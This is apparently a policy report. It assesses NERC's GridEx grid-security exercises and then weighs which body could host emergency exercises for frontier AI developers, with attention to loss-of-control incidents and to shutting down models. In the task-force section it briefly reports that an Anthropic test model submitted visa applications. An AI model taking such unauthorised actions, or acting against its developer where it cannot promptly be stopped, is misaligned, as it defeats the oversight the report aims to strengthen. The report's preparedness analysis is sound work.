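Manny Cancel put the number of utilities in North America at 3,300, which allows a rough estimate of the share that took part in GridEx VIII. If every participating organization had been a utility, the share would have been about 11 percent. The real share must be lower, because the count also includes gas companies, government agencies and others. If utilities made up about half of the participants, as they did in 2013, the share was nearer 6 percent. About 9 percent of the roughly 900 electric cooperatives in the United States joined GridEx VIII, compared with 4 percent in 2023.

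E-ISAC's membership would be a narrower denominator, since only its members and partners could register for GridEx VIII. But utilities that have never joined E-ISAC may also not receive its warnings, and leaving them out would make GridEx's coverage look better than it is.

GridEx can reach much of the grid even with a low share of utilities, because most of the 3,300 are small and many own only local wires. The organizations with authority over wide areas are far better represented. Sythe said that for the last couple of exercises E-ISAC had brought in teams from every reliability coordinator in North America to help with the design. An exercise with all of those coordinators and the hundred largest utilities would cover most of the bulk power system, even if it included only a few percent of the companies.

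NERC keeps a register of the companies its standards cover, so it could calculate what share of generating capacity and high-voltage lines participants owned, and how many customers they served. It could also report how many organizations ran the full exercise, how many used a lighter version and how many only observed. Those figures would show whether a larger turnout had extended practice to new parts of the grid.

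## Collecting lessons and acting on them

NERC knows more about who joined GridEx than about how well they did. E-ISAC doesn't send observers into control rooms during distributed play, so it relies mostly on a questionnaire that planners fill in afterwards. Outsiders have trouble finding out what became of the recommendations. In 2022 NERC said that each recommendation from the executive tabletop would get an owner and periodic status updates, but it doesn't appear to have published any updates.

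The results of some recommendations can still be tracked. Utilities now have a program for lending each other cybersecurity staff, which the industry traces to the 2015 exercise. They have had less success with backup communications, a problem that NERC and E-ISAC have raised repeatedly since at least 2017.

### What E-ISAC learns from planners

In 2023, 82 of the 252 registered organizations (about a third) answered the after-action survey. In 2021, E-ISAC received 57 responses from an exercise with 293 organizations, or about one for every five organizations.

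With so many organizations missing, even a very positive result would leave the true figure uncertain. Suppose 74 of the 82 respondents (90 percent) had said that their response plans worked. The true figure for all the organizations could then be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the other 170 would have agreed, to 97 percent, if all of them would have. The organizations that didn't answer probably had a worse experience on average, because a planner who gave up halfway has little reason to fill in a form, though some annoyed planners may respond in order to complain.

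E-ISAC also sends the survey to planners, who wrote their organization's version of the exercise. They can reliably report whether the materials arrived late or the software worked, but they are worse at judging whether their own injects were hard enough. They also may not know that a player had nothing to do for most of an afternoon.

The companies have better evidence, because their planners can record how players responded to each inject and how long it took. But companies keep their reports private, and E-ISAC sees only what they choose to share. Fifty utilities could therefore find the same weakness without E-ISAC realizing it was common.

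E-ISAC can count some actions for itself. In the 2017 exercise, players submitted 244 practice versions of the form used to notify the Department of Energy of a grid emergency, and 132 of the event report that NERC's standards require. These figures are more useful than opinions because they record what players did. But they don't show how many organizations forgot to file a report or filed one too late. E-ISAC could work that out if planners told it beforehand which injects should lead to a report and by when.

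### Grading its own exercise

NERC sets objectives for GridEx and then judges whether it met them. GridEx IV had six, according to National Law Review's *Electric Reliability Update* (2018): to exercise response plans, expand local and regional response, engage the industries the grid depends on, improve communication, gather lessons and engage senior leaders. NERC concluded it had met them all. After GridEx V in 2019, it rated all but one of its objectives achieved.

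Several of the 2017 objectives would have been hard for NERC to fail. It could exercise response plans just by holding the event, gather lessons by sending out a survey, and engage senior leaders by bringing them together. A utility could overlook every sign of the simulated attack and NERC would still meet those objectives. An exercise that exposed such a failure might even be very useful to the utility, provided someone fixed the problem afterwards.

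"Improve communication" is a more demanding goal, but NERC would need to measure communication before and after the exercise to know whether it met that goal. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches evaluators to rate each task on a four-step scale, from performed without challenges to unable to be performed. If GridEx evaluators rated a task such as reaching the reliability coordinator on a backup phone, NERC could report how many organizations completed it.

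People who run or take part in the exercise have also vouched for its results. RTO Insider's *NERC* article from 2022 quoted NERC and federal officials saying that GridEx VI had helped prepare the industry for the threats it then faced. They were well placed to know, but they also had reason to think well of an exercise they had worked on.

There is little independent evidence on whether GridEx makes utilities better at responding to attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined grid cybersecurity more broadly, and FERC reviews NERC's performance every five years, starting from an assessment that NERC writes. Neither they nor academic researchers appear to have published an evaluation of this question.

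Such an evaluation would be difficult. A researcher could compare how participants and non-participants coped with real incidents, but well-prepared utilities are probably more likely to join GridEx and might have coped better anyway. It would be easier to follow the same utilities through two or three exercises and see whether they corrected their earlier mistakes, though the researcher would need the companies' private reports.

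Outsiders already evaluate emergency exercises at American nuclear plants. The plants hold a large exercise with state and local authorities every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant's staff, FEMA evaluates the authorities, and both agencies publish their findings. But plant owners must take part, and they know what the evaluators will look for. If NERC did the same at every GridEx site, many volunteers would probably decline to take part, so it would do better to start with a few willing utilities.

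### From the tabletop to an action plan

After the executive tabletop, E-ISAC drafts recommendations and brings the participants back together the following March to discuss them. NERC publishes them in its report on the exercise. The ESCC and its government counterpart are then supposed to decide who will carry out each one.

Participants in the GridEx VII tabletop agreed in late March 2024 on the recommendations in E-ISAC's report, Daily Energy Insider reported. Manny Cancel, then head of E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons were of no use "if we don't put them into practice", and said that several companies had already started doing so. E-ISAC was also preparing an action plan for its industry and government partners.

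Getting participants' agreement before publishing makes sense because E-ISAC can't order a utility or a federal department to do anything, and a chief executive who has approved a recommendation will find it harder to ignore. But people who would have to do the work can also ask for softer wording. After GridEx IV, for example, NERC recommended considering whether the grid's mix of fuels left it vulnerable to "common mode failures", in which a single cause disables many power plants at once. This vulnerability is serious, since damage to one pipeline can stop several gas plants, but a utility could carry out the recommendation by discussing the problem without changing anything.

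NERC has also become vaguer about what happens next. In its 2022 report on GridEx VI, it wrote that the ESCC and the government council would assign owners and provide periodic updates on progress. Its 2024 wording didn't repeat that commitment as clearly. The councils may have followed the same procedure both times, but outsiders can't check without a public list of owners or results.

Changes in the federal government have also been an obstacle for the councils. Recommendations from GridEx VII needed attention through 2024 and 2025, and in that time a new administration took office and ended the legal arrangement under which the councils held closed meetings. Officials who agreed to a recommendation in March 2024 might have left their jobs before anyone asked what they had done about it.

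At E-ISAC, following up is part of Sythe's job, along with planning the next exercise and running training webinars (Texas RE, 2024). This combination suits improvements to GridEx itself, because the person who hears the complaints can change the design. It works less well for a recommendation that needs the Pentagon or a telephone company to act. Sythe can remind them, but planning the next exercise may take priority because it has a fixed deadline.

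Even if the details have to stay private, NERC could publish how many recommendations the owners have completed and how many are overdue. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't force anyone to follow its safety recommendations either. But it publishes them, tracks the replies and labels each reply acceptable or unacceptable, so the public can see when an airline or a federal agency does nothing.

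### Backup communications

After the 2017 exercise, E-ISAC's preliminary findings addressed the resilience of communications and emergency contact between utilities and their reliability coordinators. In 2024, recommendations from the GridEx VII tabletop included ways to keep voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider. In 2026, NERC asked reliability coordinators and the ESCC to improve how they communicate so they could still work together in a large emergency, ThreatBeat reported.

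The industry was considering several remedies in 2017. One was government services that give certain callers priority when telephone networks are congested. A utility can sign up easily, but priority doesn't help if an attacker has blown up the telephone exchange. Another was high-frequency radio, which can reach hundreds of miles without towers or cables in between. But it carries little data, and someone on each night shift has to know how to use it.

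NERC's standards already require reliability coordinators and the main control centers to have a backup way of speaking to each other that doesn't use the same infrastructure as their everyday line, and to test it every month. But two operators testing a satellite phone on a normal day learn little about whether it will work when every utility in the region is trying to use one. The standards also don't cover most of the others whom utilities call in GridEx, such as police, gas companies and state officials.

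Data links are harder to replace than voice links. An operator can read out a few voltages over the phone, but a control center takes in thousands of readings every few seconds. Replacing that link may require a private fiber line or a radio network, which needs frequencies that the Federal Communications Commission controls. Even after spending a great deal, a utility could still depend on someone else's cable.

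In January 2020, FERC used its own powers to address part of this problem, ordering NERC to require utilities to protect the availability of data links between control centers. The revised standard took effect in July 2026. FERC gave the order while reviewing an earlier standard, so little of the credit belongs to GridEx. The change took six and a half years, which gives some idea of how long a communications problem can remain unresolved even after a regulator orders a fix.

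NERC can reasonably argue that the repeated recommendations are not a sign of failure, because planners attack communications on purpose and make the scenario harder when players cope. If most utilities could now manage without ordinary telephones, a good planner would take away their radios as well. Players would struggle again, and NERC would repeat its recommendation for better communications even though the industry had improved.

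The record gives that reply some support. In 2017 the weak connection E-ISAC identified was between utilities and reliability coordinators. In 2025 it was further up the chain, between reliability coordinators and the ESCC. Planners may have shifted their attention because utilities had fixed the earlier weakness. But E-ISAC hasn't published any measurements of that earlier connection, so utilities may still have trouble with it and the planners may just have found another weakness.

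The ESCC's difficulties are harder to explain this way. In 2018 NERC recommended improving information sharing for the ESCC and its government counterpart, Daily Energy Insider reported at the time. Eight years later NERC was still recommending better communication with the ESCC, even though handling emergencies is the ESCC's main job. The later problem may involve different people and equipment, but one would expect the ESCC to have had several working ways to reach the reliability coordinators by then.

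E-ISAC could check whether performance is improving by repeating one test without making it harder. In 2027 it could ask every reliability coordinator to reach the ESCC's staff without ordinary phones or email, and record how long each took. It could then repeat the test in 2029. Planners could make the rest of the scenario as difficult as they liked.

### Cyber Mutual Assistance

The Cyber Mutual Assistance Program is the best-known change the industry credits to GridEx. Daily Energy Insider traced it to GridEx III in November 2015, when industry executives discussed what utilities would need after a large cyberattack. The ESCC set up the program the following year.

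Its members sign a confidentiality agreement in advance and name someone to handle requests. A utility under attack can ask for people, equipment or advice, and each of the other members decides whether to help. Signing in advance saves time in an emergency because lawyers don't have to negotiate an agreement before an outside expert can look at the utility's network.

GridEx may not have been the only cause. On December 23, 2015, five weeks after the exercise, hackers remotely opened switches at Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. American executives would surely have discussed how to help each other after that, even without GridEx. But the exercise had already made many of them think about the problem, so they may have acted faster. The timing fits either explanation, and both probably had some effect.

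At GridEx IV in 2017, 43 utilities practised using the program by simulating mutual assistance. They made up about a tenth of the participating organizations, although many of the others weren't utilities and would have had no reason to use the program. NERC's report recommended that the industry keep promoting it, according to Daily Energy Insider. Players used it again in 2019.

During one exercise, executives noticed that they had no way to share cyber experts. They created one within about a year and had staff try it out in the next exercise. The change was fairly easy because the chief executives on the ESCC could commit their own companies' staff and didn't need permission from Congress or much new money.

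It is less certain how well the program would work in a large attack. After a hurricane, a utility in Ohio can send repair crews to Florida because the storm isn't heading for Ohio. If malware spreads through software that both utilities use, the Ohio utility may want to keep its analysts at home. Visiting experts also need to understand the victim's control system and get access to it. NERC's standards normally require a background check and training first, although utilities can make exceptions in some emergencies.

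North American utilities haven't suffered a cyberattack big enough to show whether they would send each other help. Planners could learn more by having several utilities ask for help at once and requiring the others to name the people they would send. Security managers may offer less if they have to name two analysts to give up for a week than if they only have to say yes.

### Earlier materials and an easier exercise

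Participants have also asked E-ISAC to deliver planning materials earlier. This should be one of the easiest requests to meet, since E-ISAC controls most of that schedule.

Outsiders can't tell whether planners now get more time, because E-ISAC hasn't published the dates on which it delivered the main materials for each exercise. It is encouraging that PJM outlined the GridEx VIII scenario to its members in June 2025, five months before the exercise, and that registration for GridEx IX was open more than a year ahead. But planners can't customize an outline, and registering early is little help if the event list arrives late.

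E-ISAC may also have a reason to finish the scenario late. If it finished a year in advance, it would have to leave out recent attacks, and the volunteers who help write the scenario would have to start soon after the last exercise. It could avoid much of this by delivering the technical events early, because planners need months to prepare a simulator for something like a failed substation. It could add a few current details later, such as which country the attackers come from, because planners can change those in a few minutes.

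Efforts to make GridEx easier to join are better documented. After GridEx VII, NERC recommended making the exercise accessible to a wider range of organizations. By the next exercise, two years later, E-ISAC had introduced GridEx-in-a-Box and the discussion version, which APPA described as a direct result of that recommendation. Daniel Graham, the chief security and compliance officer at Basin Electric Power Cooperative, explained the new options to other utilities in an article for MRO.

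Earlier reports had also recommended involving more Canadian organizations. NERC's report on GridEx VIII includes a map, reproduced by RTO Insider, that shows distributed-play participants by state and province and the change since GridEx VII. NERC counted companies that operate in several places only at their headquarters, so the map undercounts the areas where people practised. Readers can still use it to check whether Canadian participation grew. It would help if NERC published similar data for its other recommendations.

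### Drones and the GridEx VIII recommendations

According to APPA, NERC's GridEx VIII report makes recommendations to the electricity industry, the industries it depends on, and governments. E-ISAC is responsible for most of the improvements planned for GridEx IX, but not for many of the report's recommendations.

On drones, NERC asked the U.S. and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify equipment that utilities can legally use, and to clarify what help the government would provide. Utility Dive reported that participants also wanted the government to decide the safest way to stop a drone over a power plant or substation.

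Even detecting a drone can raise legal questions. A utility can usually watch for drones with cameras or radar without much difficulty. But some other detectors intercept the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, and federal agencies warned in 2020 that using them might break wiretapping laws. Utilities use detection equipment partly to learn what drone traffic is normal near their sites, which helps them notice a drone that keeps returning to the same transformer. They still have to call someone else to deal with it.

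The danger from drones predated 2025. In 2020 a modified drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania, and the following year federal law enforcement warned state and local officials that its owner had apparently meant to target energy infrastructure. By the time NERC released its report, the United States was at war with Iran, which had used drones against American troops, and the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly urged energy companies to increase their security.

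Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, which sells airspace security systems, told Utility Dive that the wider police powers in the December 2025 defense law should make it more practical for utilities to work with local authorities. The law passed before NERC published its recommendation, so the recommendation can't have caused it.

The new powers will help only if the police are close by. A small drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers a mile in a minute and a half, and many substations are much more than a mile from the nearest officer with the right equipment. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, wants companies to be able to restrict drone flights near critical sites and stop drones that enter. Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration in 2016 to let operators of such sites apply for flight restrictions, but the agency hadn't finished the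 rule when GridEx VIII took place nine years later.

NERC's request was much more modest. Agencies could agree on a list of permitted detectors without needing Congress to act, and tell utilities whom to call when a detector spots a drone. If the governments haven't done this by GridEx IX, it will be hard to attribute the delay to the difficulty of changing the law.

NERC also wants military bases and the electricity industry to share what they know about the bases' power needs. A base commander knows which buildings support an urgent mission, and the utility knows which lines and substations supply those buildings. Some of the military information may be classified, and few utility planners have clearances. The bases and utilities could probably still make progress by agreeing on how many hours each base can run on its own generators and which substation it needs restored first.

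### Who has to act

Judging by the cases above, E-ISAC tends to finish the improvements it can make itself, while recommendations that need money or legal changes from others tend to reappear in later reports, though there are some exceptions.

| Recommendation | Who has to act | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Make GridEx easier to join | E-ISAC | Done for the next exercise |
| Deliver planning materials earlier | E-ISAC | Some signs of progress, but no published delivery dates |
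| Share cyber experts | Utilities | Program set up in 2016 and used in later exercises |
| Strengthen backup communications | Utilities, telecommunications companies and governments | Partial fixes, but the subject keeps returning |
| Clarify what utilities can do about drones | U.S. and Canadian governments | Police have more power, but utilities still can't stop drones in flight |

Cyber Mutual Assistance doesn't fit the simplest version, because E-ISAC couldn't have created it alone. A recommendation seems more likely to be acted on when the people who agree to it can carry it out with their own staff and budgets. The ESCC's members could share their own cyber experts, but they couldn't fix telephone networks or settle the questions about grid security emergency orders, which were still in NERC's report after GridEx VI.

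In its preliminary findings in 2017, E-ISAC called for more participation by other industries, which it could only partly control. It could write water utilities into the 2023 scenario, but it couldn't make a water company spend two days taking part.

Five cases aren't enough to prove the point, and they may not be typical, because NERC and the trade associations have more reason to publicize a finished program than an abandoned one. Preparing slides is also much easier than keeping a region's data links running after a bombing, so E-ISAC might finish its own tasks sooner even if it had authority over everyone else.

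NERC could make its harder recommendations more likely to be carried out by including a first step that a participant can take. Besides asking defense installations and industry to develop a shared picture, it could ask one base and its utility to agree by June on which circuits the base needs, and name the two people responsible. They might find that the work takes a week, or that a secrecy rule makes it impossible. Either finding would be useful before trying the same thing at every base in two countries.

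## Who could run a recurring exercise among frontier AI developers

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran two short exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have since agreed to warn each other about threats. But no organization appears to bring them together regularly to practise for an emergency, as E-ISAC does with utilities.

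The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that six large AI companies support, is probably the best placed to start a recurring exercise. It would need a government partner. Developers would also need stronger legal protection than they have now because, like utilities, they will be reluctant to show their weaknesses to anyone who might punish them.

### Two exercises in 2024 and little since

CISA held the first AI tabletop exercise on June 13, 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants discussed how they would share information and respond together to a cybersecurity incident affecting a system that used AI. CISA said the exercise lasted four hours, which is a quarter of the time that PJM scheduled for distributed play in GridEx VIII.

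Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different response plan from an ordinary hack. A company can reset stolen passwords, but if someone tampers with a model's training data, the company may not know which of the model's answers have changed and may have to retrain the model.

The second exercise took place that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data. It simulated an attack on AI in the financial industry. The two exercises involved about 150 people. The aim, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, was to learn what companies and governments would need to tell each other beyond the usual details of a hack. The resulting playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, lists what a company should report after an attack on an AI system and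 explains what CISA does with the information.

CISA finished the playbook seven months after the first exercise, which is quick by GridEx's standards. That speed also fits the pattern in NERC's record, because CISA could write the playbook by itself. But the playbook was written for cyberattacks and offers little help with a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't promptly stop or correct it.

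CISA doesn't appear to have held a third exercise, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Companies have done some planning of their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry was privately preparing for worst cases. Companies need to plan for an angry public, but doing so doesn't test whether their engineers could contain the emergency that made people angry.

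Other projects resemble exercises but don't test how AI companies would respond to an emergency. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. foxxelabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative* calls it a "pilot exercise", but METR was assessing the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, and nobody had to respond to a simulated emergency. It is still encouraging that four rivals let the same outsider examine something so sensitive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs tabletop games whose players have included people from AI companies. Players take roles such as the US president, which helps them think ahead but doesn't test their employers' emergency plans.

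### NERC's new rules for data centers

The simplest option would be to ask NERC to run the exercise, since it already knows how to run one and will soon deal more closely with the AI industry. In August 2026 it proposed to register the owners and operators of large "computational loads", which include AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Registered companies would have to follow NERC standards, as power plant operators do now.

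Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) puts the registration thresholds at 50 megawatts of demand and a 100-kilovolt connection. The largest AI data centers use many times that much power. FERC has ordered NERC to file the registration rules and a first set of standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

NERC is in a hurry because many data centers protect their computers by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. One site can do this harmlessly, but when many do it at once, power plants are left producing far more electricity than customers are using.

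On July 22, 2026, a power line fault in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, cut PJM's load by almost 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 percent. Operators rebalanced the system in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows. But PJM also saw large swings in voltage and frequency, and the chair of its operating committee said the facilities were disconnecting too early. NERC had already issued its highest level of alert in May, as Utility Dive's *Reliability* reported, and told grid companies to take seven actions on how they model, study and control these loads.

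Section 215 lets NERC write standards only for the reliable operation of the bulk power system. A rule about how a data center responds to a voltage dip clearly fits, and so might a rule protecting the controls that disconnect the data center from the grid. A rule about whether a developer can stop a misbehaving model doesn't fit, because the model could do great harm without affecting the grid.

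Developers rent much of their computing from cloud providers, so NERC could register a data center's owner and operator without having any relationship with the developer whose models run there.

The two kinds of emergency could still overlap. A developer that cut power to a very large computing cluster to stop a model would cause a sudden loss of load, much like the one in July. The grid operator would want a warning, even a short one. E-ISAC could invite data center operators to practise giving that warning in GridEx IX, but someone else would have to run an exercise on the events leading up to it.

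### The candidates

NERC could bring utilities together because it had a legal mandate, a steady income, enough trust from its members, a barrier between the exercise and enforcement, and access to senior officials. None of the possible hosts for an AI exercise has all five.

| Body | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | Can it punish developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, for comparison | Has run GridEx since 2011 | Electricity suppliers, through compulsory charges | It can fine utilities, but not AI developers as such |
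| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | Its member companies | No |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Proposed in July 2025, with no clear sign that it has opened | Not settled | Not under the proposal |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Operating | Federal budget | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | First official meeting in October 2026 | Federal budget | Not itself, but one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission |
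| California's Office of Emergency Services | Designated by state law to receive AI incident reports | State budget | No, but the state's attorney general can seek fines |

**The Frontier Model Forum** is the organization developers have most reason to trust. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that what members shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements". The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't verify this.

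The agreement also limits how members may use the information, but they may use it to strengthen their incident response plans, which suits an exercise well. However, the agreement covers flaws in AI models, and an exercise might instead reveal a problem in how a developer is organized, such as nobody on the night shift having the authority to shut a model down. The Forum's lawyers would probably need to add such findings to the agreement before members could discuss them freely.

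The Frontier Model Forum has written that organizations respond better if they have tested how they escalate a problem and already know the outsiders they will need, which is part of the case for an exercise. The Forum's account of its work lists grants, technical reports and congressional testimony, but it doesn't appear to have run a crisis exercise.

The Forum's main weakness is that members can leave. It also lacks at least one important developer, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The Forum has said it wants to include other frontier companies and is exploring how to share information with governments. An exercise might be a good way to bring in a newcomer, because a company could take part for a day before agreeing to share real vulnerabilities.

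**The proposed AI information sharing center** would be closest to E-ISAC in name. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead it, working with the Commerce Department and the national cyber director, to share AI security warnings across critical infrastructure. Its main users would therefore be the hospitals, banks and utilities that rely on AI systems, along with the companies that build those systems.

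That would make it a useful participant in a large exercise, since someone must warn a hospital that its AI software is no longer safe to use. It would be less suited to hosting a discussion among a few developers about their own failures. It may also take a long time to earn anyone's confidence.

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This was partly an argument for the Forum itself, but the history of E-ISAC supports the claim, since some utilities' lawyers still distrusted E-ISAC more than twenty years after it began.

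**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation** is the strongest candidate inside the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and doesn't issue fines. Meserole noted that many developers already have voluntary channels to the center, and cited a May 2026 deal for the government to review models for national security risks before release. The center's staff may therefore know more about what the newest models can do than anyone else outside the companies.

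The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a less secure position than NERC. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute, without a specific law authorizing it, then renamed it and narrowed its purpose in June 2025. It depends on annual federal budgets, so a government shutdown could interrupt its planning. Companies would also want to know whether the public could request documents they had given it, and Meserole asked for clearer rules on this.

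**The Super Intelligence Force**, a White House task force, has more access to power than any other candidate. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would answer to the president and the White House chief of staff. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Its first official meeting, on October 15, 2026, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

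*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

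That message is reasonable for real incidents, but it is unlikely to draw developers into an exercise, because they would be describing their failures to a group that includes the head of an agency that can take them to court. NERC at least has rules that separate E-ISAC from its enforcement staff. The task force would do better to let someone else run the exercise and to send officials to the tabletop, where developers need to learn who in the government can decide what.

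The task force's work builds on a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump has called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. If it does, a one-sentence requirement that each developer test its emergency plan every year would give AI companies a reason to practise similar to the one CIP-008 gives utilities.

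### State laws and bills in Congress

California went further than the federal government with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours, whereas a utility has one hour to report a cyber incident.

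The office has long run exercises for earthquakes and wildfires, and several leading developers have their headquarters in the state. But it can't give companies access to classified intelligence or speak for federal agencies, and an incident could easily begin in another state or country. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, puts a new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department is a regulator with a reputation for large fines, so companies might treat an invitation from it like an audit.

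Congress could create a stronger host. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced models, including for loss of control. Developers that released a model without taking part could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department knows what a national exercise involves from taking part in GridEx, but the program running the exercise would also be testing companies' products and deciding whether they had complied. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

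Anthropic has circulated a milder draft. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would then have less to fear from a government host, but they might also have less reason to take part unless Congress required them to test their plans.

### Quantum Dawn

The Forum has no power over its members, but an industry body can keep a series of exercises going without such power. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, has run its Quantum Dawn exercise roughly every two years since 2011.

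In the 2013 exercise, attackers disrupted stock trading, and firms had to decide with the exchanges and the government whether the market could stay open, a question no bank could have answered alone. About 50 organizations took part that year. In 2019, when SIFMA opened the exercise to the rest of the world, more than 180 took part, including regulators and central banks. SIFMA has also hired consulting firms to watch the exercises and help write up the lessons, so it can observe players in a way that E-ISAC mostly cannot.

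But SIFMA's members also have to prepare for emergencies between exercises. Securities firms must have a plan for operating through an emergency and review it every year. Exchanges must test their backup systems with their most important members at least once a year. The firms therefore arrive at Quantum Dawn with written plans, as utilities do at GridEx. The regulators who impose these duties also attend, which gives a bank's chief executive a good reason to send someone senior.

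SIFMA also has hundreds of members, so its exercise goes ahead if one bank stays away. If one developer stayed away from an exercise run by the Forum, a sixth of the Forum's members would be missing.

The reform that finance executives most often credit to an exercise is Sheltered Harbor, a program in which banks keep protected copies of customers' account records so that people can still get their money if hackers disable a bank. It came out of a different series in 2015, the Hamilton exercises, which industry groups held with the Treasury. As with Cyber Mutual Assistance, the industry could fund the change itself, but it had worked out what was missing at exercises that government officials attended.

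Quantum Dawn suggests that the Forum could host an exercise without the power to fine anyone. It is weaker evidence that developers would keep coming for fifteen years with no legal duty to have a plan. The most promising arrangement for now is for the Forum to invite the companies and keep their confidential reports, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation helps write the scenario and brings the officials. Members might still press the Forum for a flattering report, as utilities could press NERC. Before the first exercise, it would be good to have the companies agree to an outside evaluator with its own right to publish, since they would find it easier to refuse after an exercise that went badly.

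### Antitrust law

Competitors that discuss what they would do in an emergency have to avoid agreeing on how they will compete. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Although the suit isn't about emergency planning, it might make a company lawyer nervous about a tabletop exercise that asked rival chief executives whether they would all stop training models.

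Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea, and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole had also asked in June for guidance on antitrust and export control law.

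Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for most of an exercise. Federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law went further and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain cyber threat information, though Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 law clearly covers a loss-of-control incident with no attacker.

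The Forum could close much of that gap by sending its exercise plan to the Justice Department, which can say by letter in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed activity. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would help show that the companies had acted in good faith. The Forum could also keep prices, customers and release dates off the agenda, and have each company write down separately whether it would pause its own work.

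An exemption is more appealing for the hardest case, a joint decision to shut models down. If several developers discovered that their models shared a dangerous flaw, each might hesitate to shut its own down while the others kept theirs running. The government could address this by asking them all to shut down, so that the companies would be responding to an official rather than to each other. An exercise would be a good way to find out which official has the authority to ask.

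### Admitting a weakness

Suppose a developer has told the public that it can shut down any of its models within minutes, but in the exercise its staff take five hours. The company has learned something useful, but it has also created a document that a plaintiff or regulator could use against it.

Companies have good reason to worry about this. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents. A company's lawyers might advise it to skip the exercise, or to attend but write nothing down, which would be almost as bad.

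Having lawyers commission the report gives only partial protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the consultant worked under the bank's outside lawyers.

Aviation handles this better by letting pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which passes on the lessons without their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use those reports to punish them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Pilots accept this arrangement partly because NASA has no say over their licenses. Congress could similarly protect records of an AI exercise if companies gave them to a host with no enforcement role.

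Companies could use such a law to hide things the public ought to know, which is a good reason to keep it narrow. It could cover what happened in the simulation but leave real incidents and false statements about safety open to investigators. If a developer learned in the exercise that its five-hour shutdown contradicted its public promises, it would then have to fix the shutdown or change the promises.

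The Frontier Model Forum has warned against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A simulated failure shouldn't trigger one under California's law, which concerns actual incidents. But if players checked real logs during the exercise and found a genuine intrusion, the time they have to report it could start running. The host should tell them this beforehand, so that nobody is tempted to avoid checking the logs.

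### What employees may tell outsiders

GridEx depends on planners being free to tell neighboring companies what damage they plan to simulate. Staff at an AI developer would need similar freedom to share plans with other developers, but recent events may have made them more cautious.

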